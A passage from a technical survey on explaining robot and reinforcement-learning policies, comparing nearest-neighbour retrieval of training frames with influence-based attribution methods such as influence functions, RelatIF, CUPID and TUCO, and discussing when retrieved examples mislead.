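| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 65.7% |
| Evo-1 | 95.4% | 71.4% | 87.1% | 72.6% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% | 88.6% | 78.1% |
| π0 | 71.9% | 42.9% | 17.9% | 2.4% |
| SmolVLA | 82.2% | 27.9% | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% | 95.0% | 74.0% |

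The rates are similar for MolmoAct2 but not for several other policies, most clearly π0. Before fine-tuning, a lookup with π0's image vectors succeeded in 86.9% of attempts on LIBERO. After fine-tuning, the lookup succeeded in 17.9%, while the full policy succeeded in 71.9%. The fine-tuned policy can't have been relying on the nearest frame in those vectors, because the nearest frame usually led to failure. Grachev and colleagues averaged the vectors over large areas of each image and took them from only one layer, so π0 may have used details that the search discarded.

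π0-FAST differs in the opposite direction. On LIBERO-Plus, the lookup succeeded almost three times as often as the full policy. Grachev and colleagues suggest that in such models, the part of the network that produces the actions does not use all the relevant information in the image vectors. In the altered scenes, a nearest example from those vectors would often show a sensible action while the robot was doing something else.

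On LIBERO-Plus, fine-tuning improved lookups by 5 to 37 percentage points for seven of the eight models whose image vectors it changed. Grachev and colleagues also propose a measure, Local Action Consistency, for detecting a bad representation such as π0's without running the robot.

The LIBERO-Plus results give another hint that some VLAs do more than retrieve. A changed starting pose may require a movement that is not in any demonstration. Retrieval completed 58% of these variants, compared with 83% for X-VLA and 78% for π0.5. With only 60 variants of each kind, small differences mean little, but these are fairly large. Other VLAs did much worse than retrieval, including SmolVLA, which completed 13%.

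Grachev and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that retrieval would work for robots in general. Most fundamentally, retrieval cannot go beyond what its memory covers. LIBERO also favours retrieval because it has many demonstrations for each task, and the changes in LIBERO-Plus mostly leave the required movements the same. Some public models, notably π0 and SmolVLA, also performed worse than their developers had reported.

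The same conditions make it hard to tell copying from generalisation. When every test closely resembles a demonstration, the correct action is close to a demonstrated one, so any competent policy will appear to be copying. A test can distinguish the two only when the right action is missing from the data, as it was for cups between the training positions.

### Why small datasets favour copying

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training examples, and a sufficiently flexible network that does this perfectly on a finite training set will generate only the examples in that set. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain the consequence for robots in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so each training observation comes with a single recorded action. A perfectly trained policy would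 return that action every time it received that observation, even if the demonstrator might have acted differently.

Chew Chia and colleagues studied this with an artificial task in which each observation and each action consists of 16 numbers. One number in the observation determines four separate valid ranges for one number in the action, and the action's other 15 numbers are random. An output can therefore be close to a training action in all 16 numbers only if the policy has reproduced that action. They counted an output as copied if its distance to the nearest training action was at most 5% of the typical distance between two of the demonstrator's actions, and repeated the count with a limit of 25%.

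With 1,000 training pairs, the policy copied heavily on its training observations. It had seen only one action for each observation, so each time it was given that observation it chose from the same range, never the other three. With 100,000 pairs, copying fell almost to zero, and the policy used all four ranges much as the demonstrator did. Each observation still came with a single action, so the policy could only have learned this by combining information from different observations.

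The policy also copied less on new observations, especially those further from the training data. This differs from the cup experiment, where the policy kept replaying demonstrations in very unfamiliar scenes. The artificial task has no images and no movement over time, so it may not predict what a robot policy does with unfamiliar input. But it does show that a policy that copies on familiar observations may not copy on new ones, which are usually the ones people want explanations for.

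He and colleagues found a similar effect of data size in a toy model that had to learn a star shape from points on its outline. A large network reproduced its training points when the training set was small, but filled in the whole outline when trained on 100,000 points. In a workshop version of the paper, they describe memorisation and generalisation as two ends of a spectrum, with the outcome depending on network size and the amount of data. They also found that where training points were close together, even a memorising network sometimes filled the gaps. A robot policy could likewise copy in one part of its work area and interpolate in another.

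### Copying also depends on how long training lasts

The perfectly trained network is a limiting case, and real training can stop well before it. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) analyses what an imperfectly trained diffusion model can learn. It assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $m$ within a much larger space, as robot movements might if only a few quantities vary. With $N$ training examples, the gaps between examples on the surface shrink roughly as $N^{-1/m}$. The paper proves that the model can cover the surface with gaps of about $N^{-\beta/(4m)}$, where $\beta$ measures how smooth the surface is.

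The model's coverage is finer than the data's when $\beta$ is greater than 4. For a two-dimensional surface with $\beta = 8$ and 10,000 examples, the formulas give 0.01 for the data and 0.0001 for the model, ignoring constants. The model then produces realistic outputs that are not copies of any example. In the paper's experiments, this happened early in training and memorisation came later. The theory concerns diffusion models in general, not policies that respond to camera images, so it shows that such a phase is possible, but not that a given robot policy goes through it.

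Sun and colleagues found signs of the same sequence in robot policies. They split 1,000 simulated demonstrations of a threading task into two non-overlapping training sets of 200 each and kept the other 600 for testing. They trained a policy on each set, then gave both policies the same test observations and starting noise. As training continued, the two policies' actions first became more alike, then less alike. Each policy's actions also moved closer to its own training set, relative to the distance between unseen expert actions and that set.

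Neither policy had learned from the other's data, so while the two agreed, no single demonstration can have been essential to the actions they shared. A viewer could equally well have seen the nearest demonstration from either set. Later in training, the particular demonstrations mattered more, and examples retrieved from a policy's own training set became more relevant to its actions.

The success rate might not reveal this change. Sun and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of the same policies that succeeded about equally often on a single attempt. Given many attempts from each starting position, the later versions succeeded at least once from fewer positions. They had become more reliable in situations they could already handle but less likely to succeed in difficult ones, which Sun and colleagues link to overfitting on the training demonstrations.

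## Did the nearest training example cause the decision?

Sun and colleagues compared policies trained on entirely separate sets of demonstrations. Comparing policies whose training sets differ by one example shows what that example contributed to a decision. The nearest example may contribute almost nothing, because the training data often contains many others like it, and an example that looks nothing like the query can matter far more.

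### Removing one example

*Influence* is how much a decision would change if a training example were missing or had a different weight. The most direct version, *leave-one-out influence*, compares a policy trained on all the data with one trained on everything except the example in question. Let $D$ be the training data, $z_i$ one example in it, and $\theta(D)$ the parameters that training on $D$ produces. If $f(s; \theta)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to the chosen action at the query $s$, the leave-one-out influence of $z_i$ is

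$$f(s; \theta(D)) - f(s; \theta(D \setminus \{z_i\}))$$

A large positive value means the policy would have been much less likely to choose the action if it had been trained without $z_i$. A frame of play data always scores zero because the policy never learned from it.

Similarity depends only on the two observations, whereas influence also depends on the rest of the training data. A small example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a model is a line through the origin, $y = wx$, and the training data is ten copies of the point $(1, 1)$ and one point at $(10, 0)$. Least squares picks the slope with the smallest total squared error:

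$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{10}{110} \approx 0.091$$

At $x = 1$, the model therefore predicts 0.091.

| Removed from the training data | Prediction at $x = 1$ | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10/110 ≈ 0.091 | |
| One copy of (1, 1) | 9/109 ≈ 0.083 | −0.008 |
| All ten copies of (1, 1) | 0/100 = 0 | −0.091 |
| The point (10, 0) | 10/10 = 1 | +0.909 |

A nearest-neighbour explanation of this prediction would show $(1, 1)$, which has exactly the same $x$ as the query. Yet removing that point changes the prediction very little, because nine others have the same effect. The distant point decides the outcome and, unlike the neighbour, explains why the model predicts 0.091 when every nearby example has the value 1.

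A training example can contribute to what a policy learns even if removing it alone would change nothing. Without the distant point, the line would be $y = x$, and removing nine of the ten copies would not move it. Each copy would have a leave-one-out influence of zero, although together they determine the line completely. A viewer shown a nearest neighbour may therefore be right to conclude that the policy learned from cases like it, even if the policy did not act because of that particular case.

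The example exaggerates the influence of distant points, because a straight line through the origin can't bend to fit both groups. A large neural network can often fit both, in which case a distant training point may matter much less. The diffusion policy that copied its cup demonstrations had only 30 of them, so removing the one it was copying would probably have changed its movement. On a benchmark with many similar demonstrations of each task, removing any one would probably change very little.

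### Estimating influence without retraining

Exact leave-one-out influence requires a new training run for every example, which would mean about 137,000 runs for a memory the size of Grachev and colleagues'. *Influence functions* estimate the same effect from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017. In the notation of Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, the influence of example $i$ on a query is

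$$\mathcal{I}_i = g_{\text{query}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's loss (its error) on training example $i$, which lists how quickly that loss would rise as each parameter increased. The vector $g_{\text{query}}$ is the corresponding gradient for the query, where the loss is low if the policy gives the chosen action a high probability. The Hessian $H$ is a matrix describing how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts an example's gradient into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less.

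A positive $\mathcal{I}_i$ means giving example $i$ more weight would lower the loss on the query. With $n$ training examples, removing example $i$ would raise that loss by about $\mathcal{I}_i / n$.

In the line example, the same method estimates that removing a point changes the slope $w$ by about $H^{-1} g_i / n$. If the loss is half the squared error, $H$ is $110/11 = 10$. The gradient for the distant point is its error times its $x$ value, $0.909 \times 10 = 9.09$, so the estimated change is $9.09 / (10 \times 11) \approx 0.083$. The true change is 0.909, eleven times as large. For one of the near points, the estimate of −0.008 is almost exact.

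The formula fails for the distant point because it assumes that removing a point leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged. The distant point contributes 100 of the 110 in $\sum_i x_i^2$, so the curvature falls sharply without it. The estimate still ranks the distant point first, which is enough if a program only has to pick an example to show.

The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true for neural networks, and their $H$ is far too large to compute exactly. Programs approximate it instead, so a high influence score is a prediction about retraining that could be wrong.

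### Outliers that explain everything and nothing

An influential training example may be a poor explanation for a person. Barshan and colleagues trained a network to guess the language of a surname and asked which training examples had helped it label "Vasyukov" as Russian. Influence functions returned Russian names such as Tokovoi and Bakai, which the network had misclassified as Japanese. Examples like these have a high loss, so they strongly affect the parameters and, through them, many predictions.

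The same examples therefore appear repeatedly. For 10,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10, influence functions ranked only 2,279 different training images as the most helpful. The network gave the correct labels of those images an average probability of just 43%. Such images are useful for finding errors in the training data, but they do little to explain a particular prediction.

RelatIF corrects for this by dividing an example's influence on the query by its effect on the whole model:

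$$\frac{\mathcal{I}_i}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert}$$

The denominator measures how far the example moves all the parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters and the query's loss depends only on the second. Extra weight on an outlier would move the parameters by $(10, 2)$, while the same weight on a typical example would move them by $(0.5, 1)$. The outlier has twice the influence on the query. Dividing each influence by the length of the movement, about 10.2 for the outlier and 1.12 for the typical example, gives scores of 0.20 and 0.89, so the typical example ranks first.

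For "Vasyukov", RelatIF returned similar names such as Gasyukov and Tsayukov. For the photographs, it ranked 8,264 different images as the most helpful, and the network gave the correct labels of those images an average probability of 92%. When the network mislabelled a red truck as a car, RelatIF returned red cars of a similar shape, which is a plausible explanation of the error.

Barshan and colleagues then checked the scores by retraining a simple classifier. For each of 100 handwritten digits, they removed the top example chosen by each method and retrained with the same random seed, so that only the missing example could change the result.

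| Example removed | Average change in loss on the query | Average movement of the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice of influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| Top choice of RelatIF | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

The nearest neighbour had a little under half the effect of the most influential example. The changes in loss have standard errors of about 0.0025, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The example selected by RelatIF kept most of the most influential example's effect on the query and disturbed the rest of the model about a tenth as much.

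The methods also mostly chose different images. For the digits, RelatIF's top choices overlapped with the nearest neighbours by 26% to 35%, depending on how many examples the researchers compared. For a neural network trained on photographs, the overlap was 3% to 6%. The choices of ordinary influence functions overlapped with the nearest neighbours by at most 3% in either case.

RelatIF's more intuitive examples may have a drawback. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) studied training examples that are hard to classify because they partly resemble another class. They added rules to a set of text messages, for example by labelling all French messages as spam, and confirmed that the network had learned them. A good explanation of how the network classified a new French message would then include French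 messages from the training data.

With ten examples per explanation, 82% of the examples chosen by influence functions met the planted rule's condition, compared with 30% for RelatIF. The rule made the relevant messages' labels ambiguous, so these messages tended to have a high loss, and RelatIF ranked them lower as a result. In a separate test on photographs of dogs and fish, RelatIF's examples were the most similar to the query. Nematov and colleagues conclude that outliers should not always be suppressed, because they can explain decisions about other ambiguous cases.

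They didn't test nearest neighbours. A search for similar messages might do well on the French rule, since French messages resemble each other. It would probably do worse on their rule that depended only on whether a message contained four digits in a row.

### Attributing behaviour to trajectories

Removing a single frame is a poor way to measure what influenced a policy. Consecutive frames are so alike that it is like removing one of the ten copies of $(1, 1)$. Researchers therefore usually remove whole *trajectories* (sequences of observations and actions) or groups of similar trajectories.

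Deshmukh and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning in 2023. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes the 2023 method as training smaller policies without particular trajectories and attributing any change in behaviour to the missing trajectories. The method suits policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings, because researchers can leave out part of the set and train again.

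Rajapakse and colleagues adapted the approach to agents with two competing goals, such as a simulated running robot that should be fast but save energy. They recorded 25 episodes for each balance between the goals, cut them into segments of 20 steps, and grouped similar segments using latent representations from the agent's own network. They then trained one policy on all the segments and, for each group, another policy on everything except that group. If the robot is slower but uses less energy when a certain group is left out, that group probably contains examples of fast movement that uses a lot of energy.

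If only one training example is removed, its near-duplicates can still have the same effect on the policy. Removing the whole group avoids this problem, but the policy may then get worse simply because it has less data. Rajapakse and colleagues therefore give more weight to groups whose removal improves performance on one goal and reduces it on the other than to groups whose removal reduces performance on both.

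This method uses recordings of the finished agent playing, so the results show which behaviours matter to a new policy that imitates the agent, not which experiences taught the agent to behave that way. The two could differ considerably, since an agent may learn to avoid a mistake during training and never make it in the recordings.

### When the agent collects its own data

Influence is harder to define when an agent learns from its own experience, as in online reinforcement learning. Removing an early experience changes the policy, which then collects different data, whereas removing a demonstration in behaviour cloning leaves the other demonstrations unchanged.

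Suppose an untrained Space Invaders agent fires at random and hits an enemy. The reward makes it shoot more often, so its later experience contains many more hits. After training, removing the first hit from the stored data and retraining on the rest would make almost no difference, because the data contains thousands of similar hits. But if training started again without that first reward, the agent might take much longer to learn to shoot, or might learn to hide instead.

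A training example can affect a decision directly, through what the agent learned from it, and indirectly, by changing the data the agent collected afterwards. One measure of cause treats the data as fixed and counts only the direct effect, while another counts both. Restarting training measures both effects together, but it takes a lot of compute, and chance events in the new run can produce large differences of their own. Finding the nearest neighbour doesn't measure either kind of effect. The neighbour will usually come from late in training, when the agent was already playing in situations like the query, even if an early experience that looks quite different first led to the behaviour.

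Another approach is to follow the training updates. TracIn, one of the methods Nematov and colleagues tested, uses copies of the model saved during training to estimate how much each update that used an example changed the loss on the query, then adds up those changes. This fits a changing policy better than a formula that assumes a single final minimum, but it still misses the example's effect on which data the agent collected next.

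### Tracing success and failure

So far the outcome has been a single prediction or action, but robot users often want to know why the robot failed at a task, which is harder to trace to the training data. A single action is a direct output of the policy, so a program can calculate how its probability depends on the parameters. Success at a task depends on a long series of actions, each of which changes what the robot sees next. It also depends on physical events outside the policy, such as a cup slipping.

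Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, connect the two by running the policy several times and recording whether each attempt succeeds. They first define *action influence*, $\Psi_a$, which estimates how much extra weight on a demonstrated action would raise the log-probability of an action the robot took. They then combine these values to estimate the influence of a whole demonstration $\xi$ on success:

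$$\hat{\Psi}(\xi) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{r=1}^{m} \frac{R(\tau_r)}{T} \sum_{(s', a') \in \tau_r} \; \sum_{(s, a) \in \xi} \Psi_a\big((s', a'), (s, a)\big)$$

Each of the $m$ attempts, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_m$, has $T$ steps. The outcome $R(\tau_r)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A demonstration scores highly if it makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

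For example, suppose a robot succeeds in one attempt and fails in another, and the action influences of one demonstration, divided by $T$, add up to 3 in the successful attempt and 5 in the failed one. The demonstration's score is $(3 - 5)/2 = -1$. It encouraged the robot's actions in both attempts, so it could help explain them in either, but by this estimate it makes success less likely overall.

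The formula gives every action in an attempt the same credit or blame. If a robot reaches correctly for a cup and then drops it, the reach counts against the demonstrations that taught it. Other attempts in which the same reach leads to success should correct this, but only if there are enough of them. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 50 attempts on two tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder task with two arms.

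One of Agia and colleagues' experiments shows how an action and its outcome can need different explanations. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the operator slid the bin, and in the rest the operator picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin, an invisible change that made sliding unreliable. The policy slid the bin in every trial and always failed.

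The nearest demonstration would probably have shown a person successfully sliding a bin that looked the same. This would have reasonably explained why the robot slid the bin, but not why the robot failed. CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

In another experiment, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls happened more often in front of a white background. The policy learned this correlation and often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when a book lay on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 44% of attempts. CUPID identified horizontal pulls with a white background as harmful, and retraining on a better balanced selection of demonstrations raised the success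 rate to 84%, or 21 of 25 attempts.

Here the nearest like neighbour might well have come from one of the harmful demonstrations, since it would share both the background and the action. But the viewer would still have to guess that the background was the problem. Demo-SCORE, a competing method that learns to tell successful states from failed ones, seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book instead. The book was present in the failures, but the policy erred by responding to the background.

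### Choosing robot demonstrations by similarity or influence

Robot researchers mostly use influence for *data curation*, which means choosing the demonstrations a policy learns from. To compare similarity with influence, researchers can choose demonstrations by each method, train a policy on each selection, and see which policy succeeds more often. The results are only indirect evidence about explanations, because they concern large groups of demonstrations and overall success, not the cause of one action.

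*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared selecting training data by influence with selecting it by similarity, and influence did much better. In one simulated task, the policy had to put a drink can in the correct bin. Each method chose which recordings to keep from a set of 100 successful and 100 failed ones, using ten further successful recordings as a guide. Policies trained on the influence-based selection succeeded in 99.2% of attempts, compared with 76.0% for the best similarity-based method. When a real robot arm had to grasp a banana, the rates were 86.7% and 56.7%.

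The gap was largest when the robot had to pick up and place a banana after training on recordings of a peach, a mango, a snack and gum. The robot succeeded in 93.3% of attempts with influence-based selection and 20% with Behavior Retrieval, which compares observations and actions in a separately trained latent space. Lee and colleagues suspect that the different objects interfered with Behavior Retrieval's encoder. Flow Retrieval, which compares movement in the images, did better than Behavior Retrieval but worse than influence-based selection.

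The comparison favours the influence method in two ways. The similarity methods used their own encoders, although the policy's latent representation might have given better neighbours. They also selected individual moments, while the influence method kept whole trajectories, and keeping whole trajectories improved success in Lee and colleagues' own tests.

The influence score is also a kind of similarity. Lee and colleagues drop the Hessian, scale each gradient to length one, and compare a training moment with the most similar moment in the guide recordings:

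$$\text{score}(s, a) = \max_{(s', a')} \; g(s', a')^{\top} g(s, a)$$

This is a nearest-neighbour search that compares gradients instead of images or latent representations. Two moments are close if learning from them would change the policy's parameters in the same direction, even if they look different. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for measuring distance with gradients than against nearest neighbours in general.

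Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TUCO*, compared more methods on a real robot. Each method chose 600 simulated demonstrations from a pool of 1,200, and a policy trained on those and ten real ones. Success Similarity ranks demonstrations by how closely their states match those in successful attempts. CUPID, DataMIL and TUCO estimate how much each demonstration improves performance or reduces error. FAKTUAL selects a varied set.

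| Choice of simulated demonstrations | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| Random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| Success Similarity | 5.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 38.3% |
| FAKTUAL | 10.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 61.7% |
| DataMIL | 22.5% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 62.5% |
| CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

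Similarity did better than random selection on average, but only because of one task, and it did slightly worse on the other two. All three methods that estimate contributions did better on average, though FAKTUAL almost matched DataMIL. With 40 attempts per task, differences of a few percentage points mean little. Agia and colleagues also found similarity to be relatively ineffective on demonstrations of mixed quality, and suggest this is because successful and failed attempts often pass through similar states.

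TUCO's own contribution addresses redundancy. A method that scores demonstrations one by one may give its highest scores to several that teach the same thing. TUCO records each demonstration's estimated effect on every attempt separately, then favours demonstrations that support success but affect different attempts from those already chosen. An explanation that shows several examples can be redundant in the same way, because the five most influential demonstrations may all show the same movement.

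Until recently, influence estimates were practical only for small policies. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended them to billion-parameter VLAs by compressing the gradients and approximating the Hessian more efficiently. For 50 simulated tasks, this cut the computation from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. A policy trained on half the demonstrations then did about as well as one trained on all of them, with average success rates of 30.3% and 29.4%.

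On six real tasks, the policy succeeded in 102 of 150 attempts (68%) when trained on a selected two thirds of the data, and in 90 of 150 (60%) when trained on all of it. That difference could easily be chance. The advantage over training on a random two thirds, which led to 50% success, is more convincing.

Xu and colleagues also found that demonstrations selected for one VLA helped another. They chose half of the simulated demonstrations using influence estimates for π0, then trained its successor, π0.5, on them. Its average success rate was 48.8%, compared with 41.3% when trained on all of them. Agia and colleagues similarly improved π0 with demonstrations they had chosen for much smaller diffusion policies. The scores used to choose demonstrations therefore probably reflect partly the quality of the demonstrations, and not just what one particular policy learned from them. Clumsy or unreliable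 movements, for example, would harm any policy.

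## When does the nearest example say nothing about the decision?

A training example can illustrate a decision well even if removing it would change nothing, like each of the ten identical points in the line example. But sometimes a viewer who studies the nearest example learns nothing about why the policy chose its action, or comes away with a false idea, even when the example is a real frame that looks very similar to the query. This can happen for several reasons, most of which leave signs that a careful viewer can spot.

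### Nothing in the memory is close

A search returns the nearest entry even if that entry is far away. The simplest cause is a situation that the recordings don't cover. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has learned to walk through a small set of rooms to a goal, always starting in the top-left room. The agent takes nearly the same route every time, so its recordings may contain no frame from the top-right room. If someone later starts the agent there, the nearest frame comes from a different room and shows a route the agent has practised. That frame is no evidence of whether the agent will find its way from the new room.

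Frost and colleagues compared ordinary recordings of an agent with recordings that began after a separate program had moved it to unfamiliar places. People who saw the second kind did better on one of two tests of how well they understood the agent's behaviour from a new starting room.

Recording more frames narrows the gaps between them, but slowly. Like the gaps between training examples, they shrink roughly as $N^{-1/m}$, where $N$ is the number of frames and $m$ is the number of quantities that vary independently, so halving them takes $2^m$ times as many frames. That is four times as many for the position of one cup on a table ($m = 2$) and 1,024 times as many for the positions of five objects ($m = 10$). After searching 25 million frames, Olson and colleagues concluded that it isn't feasible to record enough frames to find a reasonable counterfactual for every state of a sufficiently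 complex game.

Long vectors cause a further problem called *distance concentration*: as the number of dimensions grows, the distances between random points become more and more alike. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, shows why. Take two random vectors of $m$ independent numbers, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the squared difference in one of those numbers. The average distance between the vectors is about $\sqrt{m\mu}$, which grows with $m$. The standard deviation of the distance is about $\sigma / (2\sqrt{\mu})$, which doesn't. Dividing the second by the first gives the coefficient of variation:

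$$\text{CV} \approx \frac{\sigma}{2\mu} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If the numbers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the squared difference between two of them has mean $\mu = 2$ and standard deviation $\sigma \approx 2.83$. For vectors of two numbers, the standard deviation of the distance is about 50% of the average distance. For vectors of 256 numbers, the length of the Space Invaders agent's latent representation, the average distance is 22.6 and the standard deviation is 1, or about 4%. The nearest entry is then only slightly nearer than the rest.

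Lopez Fune tested this with sets of 500 random vectors from seven distributions, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the best and second-best matches became harder to separate, and small disturbances more often changed which vector matched best. A viewer might therefore see a completely different "nearest" frame after an invisible change to the query.

Random vectors exaggerate how much distance concentration affects policies. Lopez Fune used synthetic data to isolate the effects of geometry. Real observations depend on far fewer independent quantities than a latent representation has dimensions, and recordings contain many nearly identical frames, so a query from a familiar situation usually has some close neighbours. Concentration matters most when the query has no close neighbours, because the program then chooses among entries that are all about equally far away.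 A viewer can check for this by comparing the distances to the first and the hundredth neighbour. If they are almost equal, and both are much larger than the usual distance between neighbours, the choice of frame is close to arbitrary.

A high cosine similarity is not a reliable sign of closeness. In Lopez Fune's experiments, vectors containing only positive numbers pointed in similar directions even when they were unrelated. For a Poisson distribution with mean 3, one of those tested, the expected similarity between two unrelated vectors is about 0.75. Many network layers replace negative numbers with zero, so their vectors have the same bias to some degree.

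### The same frame keeps coming back

Some entries in a large memory, called *hubs*, turn up as the nearest neighbour of many unrelated queries. *scikit-hubness* (2019) describes software for detecting hubs and mentions odd music recommendations as one result of them. It calls entries that never turn up as a neighbour *antihubs*.

Distance concentration causes hubs. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that points in a high-dimensional space lie at nearly the same distance from the centre of the data, so a point slightly closer to the centre is slightly closer to most other points. For example, random vectors of 256 numbers with variance 1 have a length of about 16 and lie almost at right angles to each other, so the distance from a query to a typical entry is about $\sqrt{16^2 + 16^2} \approx 22.6$. An entry of length 14 is only $\sqrt{16^2 + 14^2}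 \approx 21.3$ away, so it is closer to most queries than a typical entry is, although it resembles none of them.

Hubs also occur in real data. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) examined systems that find videos from written descriptions. On a standard benchmark, each system returned a few videos extremely often and others not at all. No comparable count seems to exist for a policy's recordings, but the same could easily happen there. A hub in a Space Invaders memory might be an ordinary mid-game frame. The antihubs might include the rare near-disasters that a viewer would most like to see, since unusual frames tend to lie far from the centre of the data.

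A viewer can't recognise a hub from one explanation, but after twenty they may notice that the same frame has appeared five times. Influence functions also return the same examples repeatedly, but those examples tend to be outliers.

### The distance includes features the policy ignores

A frame can be close to the query for reasons unrelated to the action. Suppose a latent representation has three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and the policy chooses between left and right using only $z_1 - z_2$, moving left with probability $1/(1 + e^{-5(z_1 - z_2)})$.

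| | Vector | $z_1 - z_2$ | Probability of LEFT | Euclidean distance to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1.0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 92% | |
| A | (1.0, 0.4, 2.0) | 0.6 | 95% | 2.00 |
| B | (0.7, 0.6, 0) | 0.1 | 62% | 0.32 |

The search picks B, although A is a much better match for the decision. The policy's confidence in LEFT is about the same in A as in the query, but in B it almost chooses RIGHT. The search ranks A lower because of its third number, which the policy doesn't use. Filtering the examples by action doesn't help, since the policy chooses LEFT in all three cases.

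Olson and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a single linear layer turns the latent representation into a score for each action, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. With six actions, five differences determine all the others, so the probabilities depend on only five combinations of the 256 numbers in the agent's last hidden layer. Two frames can therefore differ in 251 independent ways in that layer and still get the same action probabilities.

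Some of those differences help the Space Invaders network estimate the agent's future score, which it does with another output computed from the same 256 numbers. Two frames where the agent should make the same movement may be far apart because one has many more enemies left to shoot. The effect may be smaller than the count of 251 unused directions suggests, because training can leave little variation in them.

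A neighbour may not explain the decision if it has the same action as the query but quite different action probabilities. Readers can't see this difference when the display shows only the word LEFT under each frame.

### A small object makes the difference

In Seaquest, the player can have only one torpedo on the screen at a time, so firing again while one is in flight is pointless. A torpedo covers only a few pixels, yet whether one is present can determine whether the agent should shoot. Olson and colleagues published a generated counterfactual in which the agent moves without shooting, partly because a torpedo is already in the water. Their program highlighted the torpedo in red, but they note that the highlight is too small to see in the printed image.

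A pixel search can easily miss a small object that determines the policy's action. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the query shows a four-pixel bullet just above the ship. One stored frame is identical except that the bullet is missing, which changes four pixels by 1 each. Its distance from the query is $\sqrt{4 \times 1^2} = 2$. Another has the bullet in the right place, but the enemies have moved slightly, which changes 400 pixels by 0.5 each. Its distance is $\sqrt{400 \times 0.5^2} = 10$. The search returns the frame without the bullet, even if the bullet is the only reason the policy moved the ship.

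Encoders trained to reconstruct images can lose bullets too, as the Space Invaders generator did. If the policy reacts to a bullet, its own layer has to reflect the bullet, but the reaction may require only a small change in the vector. In the three-number example, lowering $z_1$ in entry B by just over 0.1 would make the policy prefer right, while a change of 2.0 in $z_3$ has no effect. Averaging can also hide small objects. If a program averages the vectors for 64 image patches, a change in only one patch shrinks to a sixty-fourth of its size.

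If several neighbours look alike but have bullets in different places, this problem may be the cause. But the same pattern appears when the search works properly and the policy actually ignores bullets, so the retrieved frames aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The reason lies in the past

Some decisions depend on events that no longer show on the screen. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) studies a simulated robot that has to pick up a cube and place it on a target a given number of times, then press a button. The scene looks much the same before the second pick as before the third, so the policy has its own memory of 32 frames, spread evenly over the episode so far and each stamped with its time. This memory is separate from any retrieval memory used to explain the policy.

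Zhang and An made the robot pause twice for five seconds. The pauses changed nothing in the scene, but successful attempts fell from 47 to 16 out of 50, and nearly all the failures came from pressing the button too early. They then repeated the pauses but kept the paused frames out of the policy's memory. Success returned to within three attempts of the original level, so the pauses had caused the extra failures through their effect on the memory.

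They also changed the time stamps without changing the frames. When time appeared to run 50% faster, successes fell to 18, and in every failure the robot pressed too early. When time appeared to run at half speed, the robot made extra repetitions. The policy seems to have learned to rely on elapsed time instead of counting. This works in the demonstrations because they proceed at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions correctly in 89% of cases.

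Suppose someone asks why the robot pressed the button after two repetitions instead of three. The nearest demonstration frame with the same action would probably show the cube on the target and the gripper moving towards the button, exactly as in the query. The cube is also on the target after every earlier repetition, so its position doesn't explain the timing. The demonstration and the query share the time on the clock, but the images don't show it, so the viewer might conclude that the robot pressed the button because the cube was in place.

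Comparing a few earlier frames as well wouldn't solve this, because the seconds before each button press also look alike. Displaying the time stamps would help here, but elapsed time isn't the only thing that affects the policy. A version trained without time stamps still succeeded in only 21 of 50 attempts with pauses, because the paused frames took up places in its memory.

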